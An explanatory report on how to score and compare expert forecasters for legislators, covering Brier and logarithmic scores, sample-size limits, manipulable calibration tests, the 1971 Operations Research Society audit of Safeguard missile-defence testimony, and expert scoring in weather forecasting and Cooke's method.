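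### The Brier and logarithmic scores

Glenn Brier proposed his score in 1950 for weather forecasts. Let q be the probability the forecaster stated, and let y be 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. The Brier score for one forecast is:

(q − y)²

A forecaster's overall score is the average of their scores on all their forecasts. A score of 0 is perfect, 1 is the worst possible, and someone who always says 50% gets 0.25. Some tournaments use a version that runs from 0 to 2, as *Hybrid Forecasting of Geopolitical Events* (2024) does, so scores from different sources may not be on the same scale.

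The logarithmic score depends only on the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. If q is the forecast probability of an event, the score is −ln(q) if the event happened and −ln(1 − q) if it did not, and lower is better. It differs most from the Brier score in how it treats false certainty. If an event fails to happen, raising the forecast from 90% to 99% worsens the Brier score from 0.81 to 0.98, but it doubles the logarithmic score from 2.3 to 4.6. A forecast of 100% that fails gets an infinitely bad logarithmic score. MacKay (2025), in *Who has the best probabilities?*, compares such a forecaster to a gambler who stakes everything on the wrong outcome and can no longer play. A legislator who mainly fears experts wrongly ruling out disasters might prefer the logarithmic score.

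Suppose two witnesses forecast the same ten events, and seven happen. One witness said 90% every time. Seven of those forecasts score 0.01 and three score 0.81, for an average of 0.25. The other witness said 70% every time, so seven forecasts score 0.09 and three score 0.49, for an average of 0.21. The 70% witness did better, and the 90% witness did no better than someone who had said 50% every time.

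### Why the scores reward honesty

Statisticians call a score "proper" if forecasters can expect their best result by stating the probability they believe. Suppose a witness believes the probability is p but states q. The Brier score the witness should expect is:

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

The witness can't change p(1 − p). The other term, (q − p)², is zero only if q equals p, so any exaggeration or hedging makes the expected score worse. A witness who believes 70% but says 90% adds 0.04 to that score. The expected logarithmic score, −p ln(q) − (1 − p) ln(1 − q), is also lowest when q equals p.

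Simpler scores can encourage exaggeration. Suppose a committee scored witnesses by the distance between forecast and outcome, without squaring it, so that a lower score was better. A witness who believed an event was 70% likely would expect a score of 0.42 by saying so and 0.30 by claiming it was certain. Counting how often a witness was right also fails, because it treats 51% and 99% as the same forecast.

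Even a proper score stops rewarding honesty if only the winner gets a prize. MacKay's mathematics department at York runs prediction tournaments for football championships. When he was leading one with a few games to go, he protected his lead by submitting more cautious probabilities than he had calculated. Forecasters who are behind have the opposite incentive. Witkowski (2021) explains in *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* that forecasters can often improve their chance of finishing first by stating more extreme probabilities than they believe. A committee that invited only the top scorer to testify would create this incentive. Witkowski describes a competition that avoids it and still gives the most accurate forecaster the best chance of winning.

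### Calibration, discrimination and difficulty

The Brier score mixes together three things that a legislator might want to know separately. To split them, group the forecasts by the probability stated. In each group, let q be that probability and g the share of events that happened, and let f be the share that happened across all the forecasts. Then, as *Boldness-Recalibration for Binary Event Predictions* (2023) sets out:

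Brier score = miscalibration − discrimination + difficulty

- Miscalibration is the average of (q − g)², with each group weighted by its number of forecasts. It is zero if events happened exactly as often as the forecaster said.
- Discrimination is the average of (g − f)², weighted in the same way. It is high if the forecaster gave different probabilities to events that happened and events that did not.
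- Difficulty is f(1 − f). It depends on the events alone and is greatest when half of them happen.

The table adds two people to the example. One always said 50%. The other said 90% for six events, all of which happened, and 40% for four others, one of which happened.

| Forecasts | Miscalibration | Discrimination | Difficulty | Brier score | Logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% every time | 0.040 | 0 | 0.210 | 0.25 | 0.76 |
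| 70% every time | 0 | 0 | 0.210 | 0.21 | 0.61 |
| 50% every time | 0.040 | 0 | 0.210 | 0.25 | 0.69 |
| 90% for six, 40% for four | 0.015 | 0.135 | 0.210 | 0.09 | 0.31 |

The witness who said 70% every time was perfectly calibrated but didn't help a legislator decide which of the ten events to prepare for. The person who varied their forecasts was slightly miscalibrated but much more useful. These figures are unreliable with so few forecasts, because in a group of four, one more or one fewer event changes the observed frequency by 25 percentage points.

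### How many forecasts does it take?

The gap of 0.04 between the 90% and 70% witnesses could easily be luck. Each time an event happens, the 90% witness does better by 0.08, and each time one doesn't, the 90% witness does worse by 0.32. If such events really happen 70% of the time, the 90% witness will do worse by 0.04 on average:

0.3 × 0.32 − 0.7 × 0.08 = 0.04

The gap on any one event varies around this average with a standard deviation of about 0.183. The standard error, which measures how far the average gap is likely to differ from its expected value by chance, is 0.183 divided by the square root of the number of forecasts. Researchers commonly treat a gap as more than luck once it reaches two standard errors. An expected gap of 0.04 reaches that threshold with about 84 independent forecasts.

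With ten forecasts, the overconfident witness would win about 15% of the time and tie about 23% of the time. Even 84 forecasts give about an even chance of a clear result, because the actual gap in scores will be smaller than expected about half the time. Raising the chance of a clear result to 80% takes about 165 forecasts. Amodei and Hammond each made only a handful of gradable forecasts at their hearings.

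Smaller differences in skill take far more forecasts to detect. Halving the gap between two forecasters' probabilities quadruples the number of questions needed. If the rival had said 80% instead of 90%, the comparison would take 336 questions instead of 84, and at 75% it would take 1,344. *Foresight Arena* (2026), which describes a contest for AI forecasting programs, estimates that it would take 2,200 to 15,500 predictions to distinguish a prediction market from a program that is nearly as good.

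Picking the best forecaster out of a large field is harder still. *A Prediction Tournament Paradox* (Aldous, 2021) simulated tournaments with 100 questions. When two people competed, a forecaster whose probabilities were typically off by 10 percentage points beat one who was typically off by 15 points 78% of the time. But when 300 people competed, with typical errors from zero to 30 points, the winner was most often around the 100th most accurate, and the very best never won. The best forecasters all gave nearly the same probabilities, so they got nearly the same score. A few of the many less accurate forecasters scored better because their errors happened to be in the direction of what occurred.

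The result depends on Aldous's assumptions. When he made everyone in the field less accurate, the better forecasters won more often. He also assumed that people's errors were independent, although experts who read the same evidence tend to make the same mistakes. Real tournaments give some reason for optimism, because the superforecasters stayed accurate over hundreds of questions and two more years. *Forecasting forecaster accuracy* reports that psychological tests help predict who will forecast well when people have little track record, but that past performance becomes the better guide as the record grows.

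### Easy questions and rare disasters

Witnesses choose what to predict, so they can get a good score by choosing easy questions. Suppose one forecaster predicts rain in a town where it rains on half the days, and another in a town where it rains on one day in ten. If both know only these averages and give them as their forecast every day, the first gets a Brier score of 0.25 and the second gets a better score of 0.09. MacKay concludes that there is no fair way to compare scores from different sets of events. An AI expert could likewise build an excellent record by predicting every month, with 99% confidence, that no AI system will win a Nobel Prize that month.

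Tournaments reduce this problem by giving everyone the same questions and comparing their forecasts on each one. They also need a rule for questions that people skip. *Hybrid Forecasting of Geopolitical Events* describes a tournament in which latecomers to a question got the other forecasters' median score for the days before they joined, so they gained little by waiting until the answer was obvious.

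An average score can also hide the skill that matters most to a legislator. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) describes a hypothetical set of 50 questions that are like coin tosses and 50 about rare events, each with a 5% chance. Someone who knew only these chances would score about 0.149. Predicting perfectly which rare events would happen, with no extra knowledge of the coin tosses, would improve that to 0.125. A forecaster who knew only the 5% chance of each rare event could also score 0.125 by giving well-calibrated forecasts of 72% and 28% on the coin tosses. If the rare events were disasters, Congress would much rather hear from the person who foresaw them, but both forecasters would have the same average score.

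### Forecasts that share a cause

The figure of 84 assumes that each forecast is a separate test, which most of the predictions in *AI 2027*, for example, are not. Statisticians can estimate how many independent forecasts a set is worth. If there are n forecasts and the typical correlation between them is r, the set is worth about:

n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)r)

If the correlation between forecasts is only 0.1, 84 of them provide about as much information as nine independent forecasts. No number of forecasts with that correlation could provide more information than ten independent ones.

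In the extreme case, all the forecasts depend on one event. *Forecasting Competitions with Correlated Events* (2023) points out that whoever was most extreme in the right direction then looks like the best forecaster. The boldest enthusiast will get the best score if AI progress speeds up, and the boldest sceptic will if it stalls, but neither result shows that the winner's confidence was justified.

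Grouping related questions gives a more realistic estimate of the uncertainty. *What a Forecasting Leaderboard Can Establish* (2026) does this for a leaderboard of models that predict series of numbers. Its 100 tasks come from only 39 families. With the tasks grouped by family, the analysis could not distinguish between any two models ranked next to each other in the top ten.

### Vague wording and long waits

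A single disputed verdict can change the ranking of two witnesses. In the example with ten events, if another grader decides that one of the three failed forecasts came true, both witnesses score 0.17. Fair graders could disagree about whether Amodei's forecast about biological weapons came true, so it would be a bad question to include in such a small set.

Forecasting questions can be flawed even when they are written to be resolved later. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (2026) reports that expert forecasters reviewed 149 such questions written by an AI system. They rejected 8.1% as ambiguous or otherwise flawed and had doubts about another 16.8%.

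Grading mistakes also weaken the incentive to be honest. If graders get 5% of the answers wrong at random, a witness who is 99% sure of something should expect the official answer to agree only about 94% of the time. The witness can then expect a better score by submitting 94% than by submitting the 99% they believe.

Many of the forecasts that legislators care about won't resolve for decades, and forecasts of rare catastrophes may take much longer to tell apart. The Forecasting Research Institute's two estimates of the yearly risk of a major epidemic caused by people are 0.3% and 1.5%. If one witness gave the lower figure every year, another gave the higher, and the higher was right, telling the witnesses apart by the same two-standard-error rule would take about 1,600 years with the Brier score and about 1,000 years with the logarithmic score.

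### Does skill carry over to policy?

A legislator usually wants to know what a bill would do, but the forecasting questions that resolve quickly are mostly about AI test scores, product releases and revenue. Someone could predict all of these well by following trends in AI and still not know how companies or courts would respond to a new law. The 2022 tournament also gave no evidence that short-term accuracy predicts accuracy about long-term risks.

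Forecasts about policy are also harder to score. Suppose a witness says that the chance of a serious AI accident is 10% without a licensing law and 5% with one. Congress will either pass the law or not, so only one of the two forecasts can be checked against what happens, and nobody can check the difference between them, which is the witness's reason for supporting the law.

Separate scores for different subjects would at least show a legislator where an expert has been tested. *Update Slope Is Bounded by Prior Calibration* (2026) recommends something similar for AI models. It compared seven and found signs that the choice of questions can strongly affect how good a forecaster looks. But splitting a record by subject leaves fewer forecasts for each subject, and most records are already too short.

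### How to pass a test without knowing anything

A committee that tests a single expert by calibration alone, over a long series of forecasts, is using a weaker test than it may seem. Foster and Hart (2023) point out that in a place where it rains every other day, someone who forecasts a 50% chance of rain every day is as well calibrated as someone who gets every day right.

A forecaster who achieves calibration by always giving a 50% chance of rain at least has to know that it rains half the time. In 1998, Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra proved that calibration doesn't require even that knowledge. Their method, published in *Asymptotic Calibration*, is almost certain to produce calibrated forecasts in the long run, whatever happens.

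A simpler trick from Olszewski and Sandroni (2008), in *Manipulability of Future-Independent Tests*, shows how this is possible. It beats an easier test, which checks only whether the average forecast matches the share of events that happened. The forecaster adds up the probabilities stated so far, counts the events that have happened, and follows three rules:

- if the probabilities add up to less than the number of events, say 100%;
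- if they add up to more, say 0%;
- if they are equal, say 50%.

After the first forecast, the sum of the forecasts and the number of events that happened differ by exactly one half. After 100 forecasts, the average forecast is therefore within half a percentage point of the true frequency. If the events alternate between happening and not happening, every forecast after the first will be completely wrong, and the forecaster will still pass.

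This forecaster would fail a calibration test, because the events they called certain never happened. Foster and Vohra's forecaster has to pick some forecasts at random to pass that test as well. Their later survey, *Calibration* (Foster and Vohra, 2011), explains the proof as a game against an opponent who chooses the events and wants the forecaster to look miscalibrated. If the forecaster knew the probabilities the opponent was using, they could state them, rounded off, and be almost perfectly calibrated. The minimax theorem, a standard result in game theory, then implies that some randomised strategy does just as well without that knowledge.

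Other researchers extended the result beyond calibration. In 2003, Alvaro Sandroni proved that an ignorant forecaster can, with high probability, pass any test that ends after a fixed number of forecasts and is unlikely to fail an expert who states the true probabilities. Olszewski and Sandroni showed that even unlimited data doesn't prevent this if the test uses only the outcomes so far and the forecasts the expert actually made.

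### What the theorems assume

These results depend on assumptions that a committee could sometimes avoid:

- The forecaster knows the test. Keeping it secret helps less than one might expect, because the forecaster can prepare for a mixture of possible tests.
- The tester has no idea which probabilities are plausible and must be willing to pass any expert who is right. With some prior knowledge, a tester can do better. Al-Najjar, Sandroni and colleagues (2012), in *Testing Theories with Learnable and Predictive Representations*, designed a test for processes that people can learn about from data. The expert has to name a date by which they will know enough to make a precise forecast, and an ignorant expert can't manipulate the test.
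- The tester sees only one forecast at a time. Olszewski and Sandroni (2009), in *A nonmanipulable test*, constructed a test that ignorant experts can't be sure of passing. But it requires a complete theory in advance, with a probability for every event after every possible history, which no witness could supply.
- The forecaster has unlimited computing power. Foster and Vohra describe a test that an ignorant forecaster could pass only by solving a number-factoring problem that is probably too hard for any ordinary computer.

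The tricks also require the forecaster to see each outcome before making the next forecast. A witness who submits ten forecasts on the day of a hearing can't do this. No list fixed in advance can be calibrated both if all ten events happen and if none do. In Congress, ignorant experts are therefore much more likely to look good by choosing easy questions than by using Foster and Vohra's method.

Foster and Vohra conclude that proper scores are good for comparing two forecasters but can't establish whether a single forecaster knows the true probabilities. For example, a Brier score of 0.21 is the best anyone can expect if the most anyone could have known was that each event had a 70% chance, but it is poor if the evidence would have allowed someone else to score 0.09.

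### Comparing experts on the same questions

It is much harder for an ignorant expert to pass a test when a better-informed one answers the same questions. In *Testing Multiple Forecasters*, Feinberg and Stewart (2008) propose looking at the occasions when the experts disagreed in a particular way, such as all the months in which one gave a 40% chance of higher unemployment and another gave 30%. Unemployment can't have risen in both 40% and 30% of those months, so if there are enough of them, at least one expert must fail. An expert who knows the true probabilities is certain to pass in the long run, whatever the others do, while an ignorant one will fail except in a set of cases that is small in a technical sense.

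Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2008), in *Comparative Testing of Experts*, reach a similar result with a simpler test, and prove that it works within a fixed number of forecasts. The tester multiplies together the probabilities that each expert gave to what actually happened, and favours the expert with the larger product. This always gives the same ranking as the logarithmic score. For the two witnesses in the example, the calculation is:

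(0.7⁷ × 0.3³) ÷ (0.9⁷ × 0.1³) ≈ 4.6

If a legislator began with no preference and was sure that one of the two witnesses had the right probabilities, the odds would now be 4.6 to 1 in favor of the 70% witness, a probability of about 82%. Ten forecasts therefore provide some evidence, even though they are far fewer than 84. But this result depends on the assumption that one of the two witnesses is right. A rival who had said 80% every time would be only slightly behind the 70% witness, at odds of about 1.3 to 1.

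Comparing experts has limits when nobody knows the true probabilities, which is probably usual in long-range AI forecasting. Foster and Vohra cite another result by Olszewski and Sandroni, that several ignorant experts can each pass a comparative test designed to identify who knows the truth. Feinberg and Stewart's stricter test nearly always prevents two ignorant experts from both passing, but it can fail a genuine expert, and it doesn't work if the experts coordinate their forecasts. A legislator can make do without an expert who knows the truth, however, because a proper score will still show, given enough questions, which of two imperfect experts was closer to it.

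In September 2025, John McGuire came close to such a comparison by asking two witnesses when they thought the singularity would happen. To score their answers, he would have needed each witness to give a probability that it would happen by the same date, under the same definition, and to give probabilities for dozens of similar questions.

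## What happened when a professional society audited testimony to Congress?

In 1969 two experts gave the US Senate different estimates of what share of America's 1,000 Minuteman missiles would survive a surprise Soviet nuclear attack in the mid-1970s. Albert Wohlstetter, a mathematical logician who had become a nuclear strategist, expected about 5% to survive. George Rathjens, a weapons analyst at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), expected at least 25%.

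Wohlstetter later asked his professional society, the Operations Research Society of America, to examine his opponents' conduct. Operations research uses mathematics to compare ways of doing something, such as defending a missile base. The society's September 1971 report is the closest precedent for an audit of AI testimony, although the society checked calculations and conduct, not whether forecasts came true.

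### Why the estimates differed

President Nixon announced the Safeguard missile-defence system in March 1969. The previous administration had planned to put a similar system near cities, where residents protested. Safeguard's main purpose was instead to defend Minuteman missiles in their silos. Nixon's officials therefore had to show that the silos would soon be in danger and that Safeguard could protect them.

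According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Operations Research Society of America (ORSA) Goes Political* (1971), a newsletter issue that took the critics' side, officials projected that the Soviet Union might build 50 of its large SS-9 missiles a year and have 420 by the mid-1970s. If each carried three warheads that could hit separate targets, there would be 1,260 warheads, slightly more than one for each silo.

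Wohlstetter assumed that the Soviets could make up for most missile failures by quickly aiming other missiles at the same silos, which specialists called reprogramming. The table uses invented figures to show how much this could matter. It assumes that 80% of Soviet missiles work and that a warhead that arrives has a 95% chance of destroying its silo.

| Soviet warheads | Reprogramming | Minuteman missiles that survive |
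|---|---|---|
| 1,260 | None | 19% |
| 1,260 | Replaces every failure | 5% |
| 2,000 | None | 6% |

Without reprogramming, most silos in the example have only one warhead aimed at them, and one in five of those warheads never arrives. Reprogramming lets the attacker send a working warhead to every silo, because 1,008 of the warheads work.

But reprogramming can't have been the whole disagreement. Two of Wohlstetter's defenders, Amoretta Hoeber and David McGarvey, made this point in one of the 19 letters that the society's journal printed as *Reactions to the Guidelines for the Practice of Operations Research* (1972). They noted that Wohlstetter had also run the calculation with more and smaller warheads on each missile and no reprogramming, and had got nearly the same result. The experts also disagreed about how accurate the warheads would be and how well the silos would withstand a blast.

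Wolfgang Panofsky, a Stanford physicist who opposed Safeguard, told senators in 1969 that the competing calculations differed only in their assumptions. He thought two other numbers mattered much more: how many SS-9s with multiple warheads the Soviets would really have, and how few interceptors Safeguard would have.

The scientists also disagreed about whether the Soviets could destroy American bombers and Minuteman missiles in one attack. Soviet submarines could hit bomber bases quickly, but missiles launched from Soviet territory would take about half an hour to arrive. Safeguard's opponents argued that an attack on either force would therefore warn the other. Supporters replied that submarines could also explode warheads above the silos to keep the Minuteman missiles from launching until the larger Soviet missiles arrived.

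Rathjens accepted that Minuteman would become vulnerable sometime in the 1970s. He mainly objected that Safeguard would then help "very, very little", because it depended on a few large radars that the Soviets could destroy first.

### The investigation

Wohlstetter wrote to the society on 8 November 1969, and its council agreed three days later to look into the matter. He wanted the society to consider how vulnerable Minuteman was, and told it that it need not cover every issue. The society sent the full letter to Rathjens and two MIT colleagues, the physicist Steven Weinberg and the former presidential science adviser Jerome Wiesner, and invited them to take part. They refused to submit to an organisation whose members included their chief opponent but none of them.

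The council received the finished report from a six-person committee in May 1971 and voted 8 to 5 to publish it. The Federation of American Scientists complained that two of the eight had helped to write it. The five who lost the vote argued that the society should not act as a court, because it had no ground rules, no power to compel evidence and no access to some of the information. Before publishing the report, the society sent drafts to the people it discussed and offered to print their comments, but the MIT scientists refused again.

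The report filled an issue of the society's journal. It began with guidelines for analysts, which few people disliked. Wagner (1972), in *Commentary on ORSA Guidelines*, praised them, as did some letter-writers who detested the rest of the report. The controversy was over an appendix with a 63-page critique of the Safeguard debate.

Another appendix reprinted a report by a Senate subcommittee on national security about the scientists' conflicting testimony. The subcommittee's chair, Henry Jackson, was one of Safeguard's leading supporters, but the disagreement among scientists was a problem for senators on both sides. One senator had asked how scientists, who were supposed to know the truth, could make such different predictions.

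### What the committee found

The committee called the critics' work "inappropriate, misleading, or factually in error", according to The Harvard Crimson's *ABM Critics Defend Senate Presentation*. It also accused them of failing to separate the role of analyst from that of advocate, as the columnist Joseph Alsop wrote in an attack on the critics that the Congressional Record's *The ABM Issue and the Security of the Nation* (1971) reprints. Its more specific findings included these:

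- Rathjens left out data that would have weakened his case.
- Wiesner accused John Foster, the Pentagon's research director, of raising his estimate of Soviet SS-9s from 500 to 600 to win support for Safeguard. Foster had been giving estimates for different years.
- Wiesner and Weinberg presented calculations as official when they were not.
- Rathjens, Wiesner and Weinberg charged the cost of all 12 Safeguard sites to the defence of Minuteman, although the system had other purposes too.

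A senator would have wanted to know about mistakes like these. Rathjens admitted one of them. He had said that Wohlstetter assumed the Soviets could replace every failed missile, but Wohlstetter had assumed they could not replace 15% of the failures.

Other findings were much pettier. Howard Margolis, an analyst who had written a long study of the debate in 1969, thought Rathjens had at first overstated how safe Minuteman was. But he pointed out that the committee left out Rathjens's public retreat two months before the Senate voted. The committee did object that Rathjens said he had used a chart and some published data together, when either one alone would have given his estimate. Margolis also noted that one alleged misreading of the chart, if it happened at all, had no effect on the number Rathjens gave the Senate.

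The committee also criticised Safeguard's supporters, though more gently. In its last two pages of analysis, it noted that the administration had mostly avoided the basic issue of how easily the Soviets could counter the system.

### The critics' objections

Rathjens, Weinberg and Wiesner called the report an outrage in a 26-page reply. They said the 1969 debate had been a political contest between the administration and its opponents, not a technical one between experts. They had also had to rely on government figures, many of them wrong or incomplete. They doubted that the society had the right to police people who were not members, or the resources to do it properly.

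Their most damaging objection was about Howard Berger, a committee member. Berger had once worked under Rathjens, who removed him from a senior position, and Berger resigned soon afterwards. According to the Federation of American Scientists, he was also a Defense Department official during the debate he was now judging. Alsop called him neutral and reported that Berger had rebutted the charge of a grudge. But even if Berger was fair, he was a strange choice to judge a former boss who had demoted him.

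Richard Garwin, a physicist who had long advised the government on nuclear weapons, thought the committee had answered the wrong question. It had spent most of its effort on how many missiles would survive without Safeguard, but Congress had to decide whether Safeguard was worth buying. Garwin explained that the system would be useful only if the Soviet force was large enough to threaten Minuteman but too small to overwhelm Safeguard. If those two sizes differed by only about 10%, the Soviets would have trouble building a force between them even if they tried.

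Garwin also thought the committee's standard of proof was unfair to opponents of the system. Supporters had to describe only one reasonable future in which the system would be desirable, while opponents had to show that it was undesirable in every reasonable future. By that standard, almost any insurance policy is worth buying, no matter how high the premium or how unlikely the accident. R. Stanley La Vallee, who supported the audit, also rejected the rule. He compared it to licensing a drug because it helps one kind of patient, unless someone can prove that it is bad for all patients.

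The committee also failed to check an easily verified claim from the other side. Garwin recalled that Foster had told senators he discussed Safeguard with the president's scientific advisers before the decision. Foster brought it to them on 17 March 1969, three days after Nixon announced it.

Philip Morse, the society's first president, objected to the idea that better arithmetic could settle the matter. As head of the US Navy's operations research group in the Second World War, he had seen that weapons were usually about a third as effective in battle as their designers had estimated. Combined with bad intelligence about the enemy, this error could make a mathematically perfect prediction wrong by a factor of ten. His staff later corrected the designers' figures for this optimism when they assessed the B-36 bomber.

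The track record Morse described was useful because it showed how wrong a certain kind of expert tended to be, but in 1969 nobody had comparable wartime data on nuclear missiles. He concluded that arguing over an error of 5% or 25% in the calculations was unscientific unless the inputs were known at least that accurately. He preferred to trust people with broad experience of judging weapons, and he thought members of Congress could assess that experience as well as any technical expert could.

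This is a good argument against false precision, but it doesn't help a senator much when experienced people disagree. It also favours whoever has held the most impressive posts. Most of the famous former advisers opposed Safeguard, as Morse did, so his rule happened to help his side.

### How the society replied

Hugh Miser, the journal's editor, argued that the society's charter had given it the job of maintaining professional standards. He also said that the report had gone through more review than a normal paper and that nobody had shown any of its important findings to be wrong. Leslie Edie, a vice-president of the society, defended its right to criticise outsiders by pointing out that astronomers had publicly criticised Immanuel Velikovsky's theories about the solar system, even though he never claimed to be an astronomer.

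Paul Gottfried, a member, made a better case for the audit than either of them. In *Reactions to the Guidelines for the Practice of Operations Research*, he argued that experts who use their professional reputations to persuade Congress take on a duty to behave as professionals. Other scientists can catch mistakes in a journal article, but nobody referees testimony to Congress, including today's testimony on AI, and the public would see a lone critic as just another party to the dispute.

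Hoeber and McGarvey answered Garwin on the technical questions and found a real inconsistency in his argument. Safeguard's opponents stressed the limits of existing Soviet missiles when they argued that Minuteman was safe, but assumed the Soviets could have any technology that seemed feasible when they argued that Safeguard would fail. Garwin did both in the same letter, suggesting first that the SS-9 might not be capable of reprogramming, and then that a few SS-9s could carry very many warheads to destroy Safeguard's radars.

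Hoeber and McGarvey also attacked Garwin's suggestion that the United States could protect Minuteman by launching the missiles as soon as it was sure an attack had begun. The committee had called this impractical without explaining why. Hoeber and McGarvey gave reasons, including the danger of starting a war by accident and the few minutes the president would have to decide. Their reasons were more useful to a reader than the committee's one-word verdict, because Garwin could dispute them.

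Robert Machol was the society's president when the report appeared. A decade later, in *The ORSA Guidelines Report*, Machol (1982) called the 1969 debate "salutary", partly because the public had heard the technological arguments explored in full for the first time. The debate he praised included the testimony his society had condemned. It is less clear whether the audit improved later debates.

### Did the forecasts come true?

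The committee could not have graded the main forecasts in 1971, because they were about the mid-1970s. The 5% and 25% estimates were also conditional on a Soviet attack, which never came, so nobody learned which was closer. The inputs were easier to check. Experts could have given probabilities for how many SS-9s the Soviets would have by 1975 and how many separately aimed warheads each would carry, and American intelligence could later have counted both.

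The Federation of American Scientists reported that by December 1971 the Soviets had still not carried out a confirmed test of truly independent warheads, two and a half years after officials had projected three on each SS-9. Rathjens said he would now raise his estimate of how many Minuteman missiles would survive. The early evidence favoured him, but the period his forecast covered was still several years away.

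The federation also published its own scorecard, under the heading "Who has been right on ABM?" (ABM stands for anti-ballistic missile). It gave Safeguard's opponents four successes on four major issues:

- They had said a defence of American cities against a Soviet attack would not work. Nixon conceded in 1969 that even the heaviest system his administration had considered could not prevent catastrophic casualties.
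- They had urged a treaty with the Soviet Union against missile defences. The two governments had since agreed to negotiate one.
- They had opposed a defence against Chinese missiles. In 1971 the Senate Armed Services Committee said that nobody had yet demonstrated the wisdom of one.
- They had said Safeguard needed smaller, cheaper radars. The Pentagon began to develop some in 1970.

The list is respectable, and the two countries did sign a treaty limiting missile defences in 1972. But the federation chose the questions and graded its own side. In most of these cases, officials eventually accepted the critics' advice, which is weaker evidence than an event neither side controlled. Opposing a Chinese-oriented system was also a recommendation, not a forecast.

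### Who should judge, and who gets to ask?

Politicians used the report immediately, mostly to support their own side of the debate. Jackson put the critique into the *Congressional Record* on 4 October 1971, three days after the first newspaper stories, and senators on the other side inserted the rebuttals. Donald Rumsfeld, then an adviser to Nixon, wrote to Machol that he had discussed the society's work with the president. He predicted that future expert witnesses would be "considerably more careful" about the quality of their arguments.

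Rumsfeld may have been right, since a witness who expects an audit has a reason to double-check. But the report came too late to help anyone vote. The Senate approved the first two Safeguard sites in 1969, after the vice-president broke a tie. On 29 September 1971, two days before the newspaper stories, it voted 64 to 21 against banning missile-defence funds, according to Voteview's *92nd Congress > Senate > Vote 214* (1971).

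The society's members knew enough mathematics to check the calculations, but many had military ties, and the dispute was between the Defense Department and its critics. So few people can understand such testimony that those who judge it will usually know the witnesses. The critics might have reduced the problem by taking part, since Alsop reported that the society had let them nominate a committee member. La Vallee proposed asking the National Academy of Sciences or a similar body to review the report. He also wanted an independent group, perhaps inside the General Accounting Office, to set out the issues and the criteria for judging them at the start of any important debate, so that scientists would know the rules before they testified. Another member complained that the society had written its rules after the debate was over.

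The committee's choice of question was probably a worse problem than its membership. The committee could reasonably check whether Rathjens had read a chart correctly, but a reader could accept every finding against him and still not know whether Safeguard would work. Newspapers reduced the findings to headlines, and the public could easily conclude that Safeguard's critics were wrong about the system because some of them had been careless.

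Wohlstetter had chosen both the people to investigate and the main question about them. Garwin warned that this power would be dangerous even with an excellent committee, because every committee sometimes makes mistakes. If a committee wrongly condemned a blameless expert 5% of the time, an opponent who could have the same expert investigated ten times would have a 40% chance of getting at least one wrongful verdict. Garwin wanted outsiders to be able to request investigations too, and suggested that the society also examine testimony on supersonic airliners and agencies' budget requests to Congress, which hardly anyone contested. Edie, answering a different critic of the report, wrote that the council would not start another investigation until the society had dealt with the question of policy.

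## Which technical fields score their experts?

Weather services routinely score their forecasters, and some studies of nuclear accidents and volcanic eruptions test experts before relying on them. Political experts seldom get a score unless they volunteer for a forecasting tournament. Even in fields that score their experts, a bad result usually has mild consequences, and outsiders may never hear about it.

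### Weather forecasting

Meteorologists had argued for more than half a century about how to grade forecasts when Glenn Brier of the US Weather Bureau proposed his score in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950). In it, he complained that forecasters often found it easier to work out which forecast would score well than to analyse the weather. He wanted a score that gave them no reason to choose forecasts that way.

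Brier tried his scoring rule on ten real forecasts of rain. On his original scale, where 0 is perfect and 2 is the worst, the forecaster scored 0.19. Someone who knew only that it would rain on three of the ten occasions could have scored 0.42 by saying 30% every time, so the forecaster could evidently tell wet occasions from dry ones.

A longer series of 85 forecasts revealed a problem:

| Forecast chance of rain | How often it rained |
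|---|---|
| 0–19% | 7% |
| 20–39% | 10% |
| 40–59% | 29% |
| 60–79% | 40% |
| 80–100% | 50% |

It rained more often when the forecast probability was higher, but only half the time when the forecast was 80% or more. Brier thought the forecaster should adjust the probabilities. He also reported some early criticism of the score, which he attributed partly to people's disillusionment at how seldom they could predict rain with confidence.

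In 1965 the U.S. Weather Bureau began to publish the chance of rain in its forecasts nationwide. Murphy and Winkler (1977), in *Reliability of Subjective Probability Forecasts of Precipitation and Temperature*, concluded that American forecasters could give reliable probabilities for rain and for maximum and minimum temperatures. Scoring probably helped, because a forecaster who gives a probability every day soon finds out what happened. But different people made the later forecasts, with better data and computer models, so nobody can say how much of the improvement came from scoring.

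The bureau's successor, the National Weather Service, also uses scores to measure what its experts add to its computer forecasts. In *Precipitation and Temperature Forecast Performance at the Weather Prediction Center*, Novak, Bailey and colleagues compared several years of human forecasts with the raw output of computer models and found that the human forecasts were better. This test is more useful than an absolute measure of an expert's skill because it compares the expert with a cheaper alternative.

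A bad score poses little risk to an individual weather forecaster. The National Weather Service (2022) tells managers to treat scores as a sign of excellence or of a need for improvement, and to keep them confidential. Under an agency policy directive, managers may not use scores as criteria for rating a person's forecasts in a performance plan. According to an older version of the agency's instruction, scores alone seldom measure the full quality of a set of forecasts. Confidentiality probably makes forecasters more willing to be scored, but it also prevents outsiders from using the scores to choose between two forecasters.

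### Cooke's calibration questions

Nuclear engineers can't learn from daily experience how often reactors release radiation. In the late 1980s, Roger Cooke, a mathematician at Delft University of Technology, developed a way to test experts on such subjects. Experts answer calibration questions from their own field without knowing the correct answers, which the organiser already knows or will soon learn. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the European Union used the method for nuclear safety in the 1990s. The World Health Organization has used it to study food-borne disease, and officials relied on it during a long volcanic eruption on the Caribbean island of Montserrat.

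Experts answer each question with a low, a middle and a high figure. They should think the truth has a 5% chance of being below the low figure, a 50% chance of being below the middle one and a 95% chance of being below the high one. *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) gives an example from a US study of food-borne illness, in which 48 experts estimated how many of 11,277 samples of raw ground beef had tested positive for salmonella in 2016. The answer was 200.

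If an expert is well calibrated, about 5% of the true answers will fall below the low figures, 45% between low and middle, 45% between middle and high, and 5% above the high figures. Nane and Cooke (2024), in *Scoring rules and performance, new analysis of expert judgment data*, set out how to measure the mismatch. Let n be the number of questions, s the share of answers that fell in a band, and p the share that should have. Add up the following over the four bands, counting an empty band as zero:

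2n × s × ln(s ÷ p)

The accuracy score is the probability that a well-calibrated expert would get a mismatch at least this large by chance, according to a standard statistical approximation (the chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom). A score near zero means that chance is an unlikely explanation for the mismatch.

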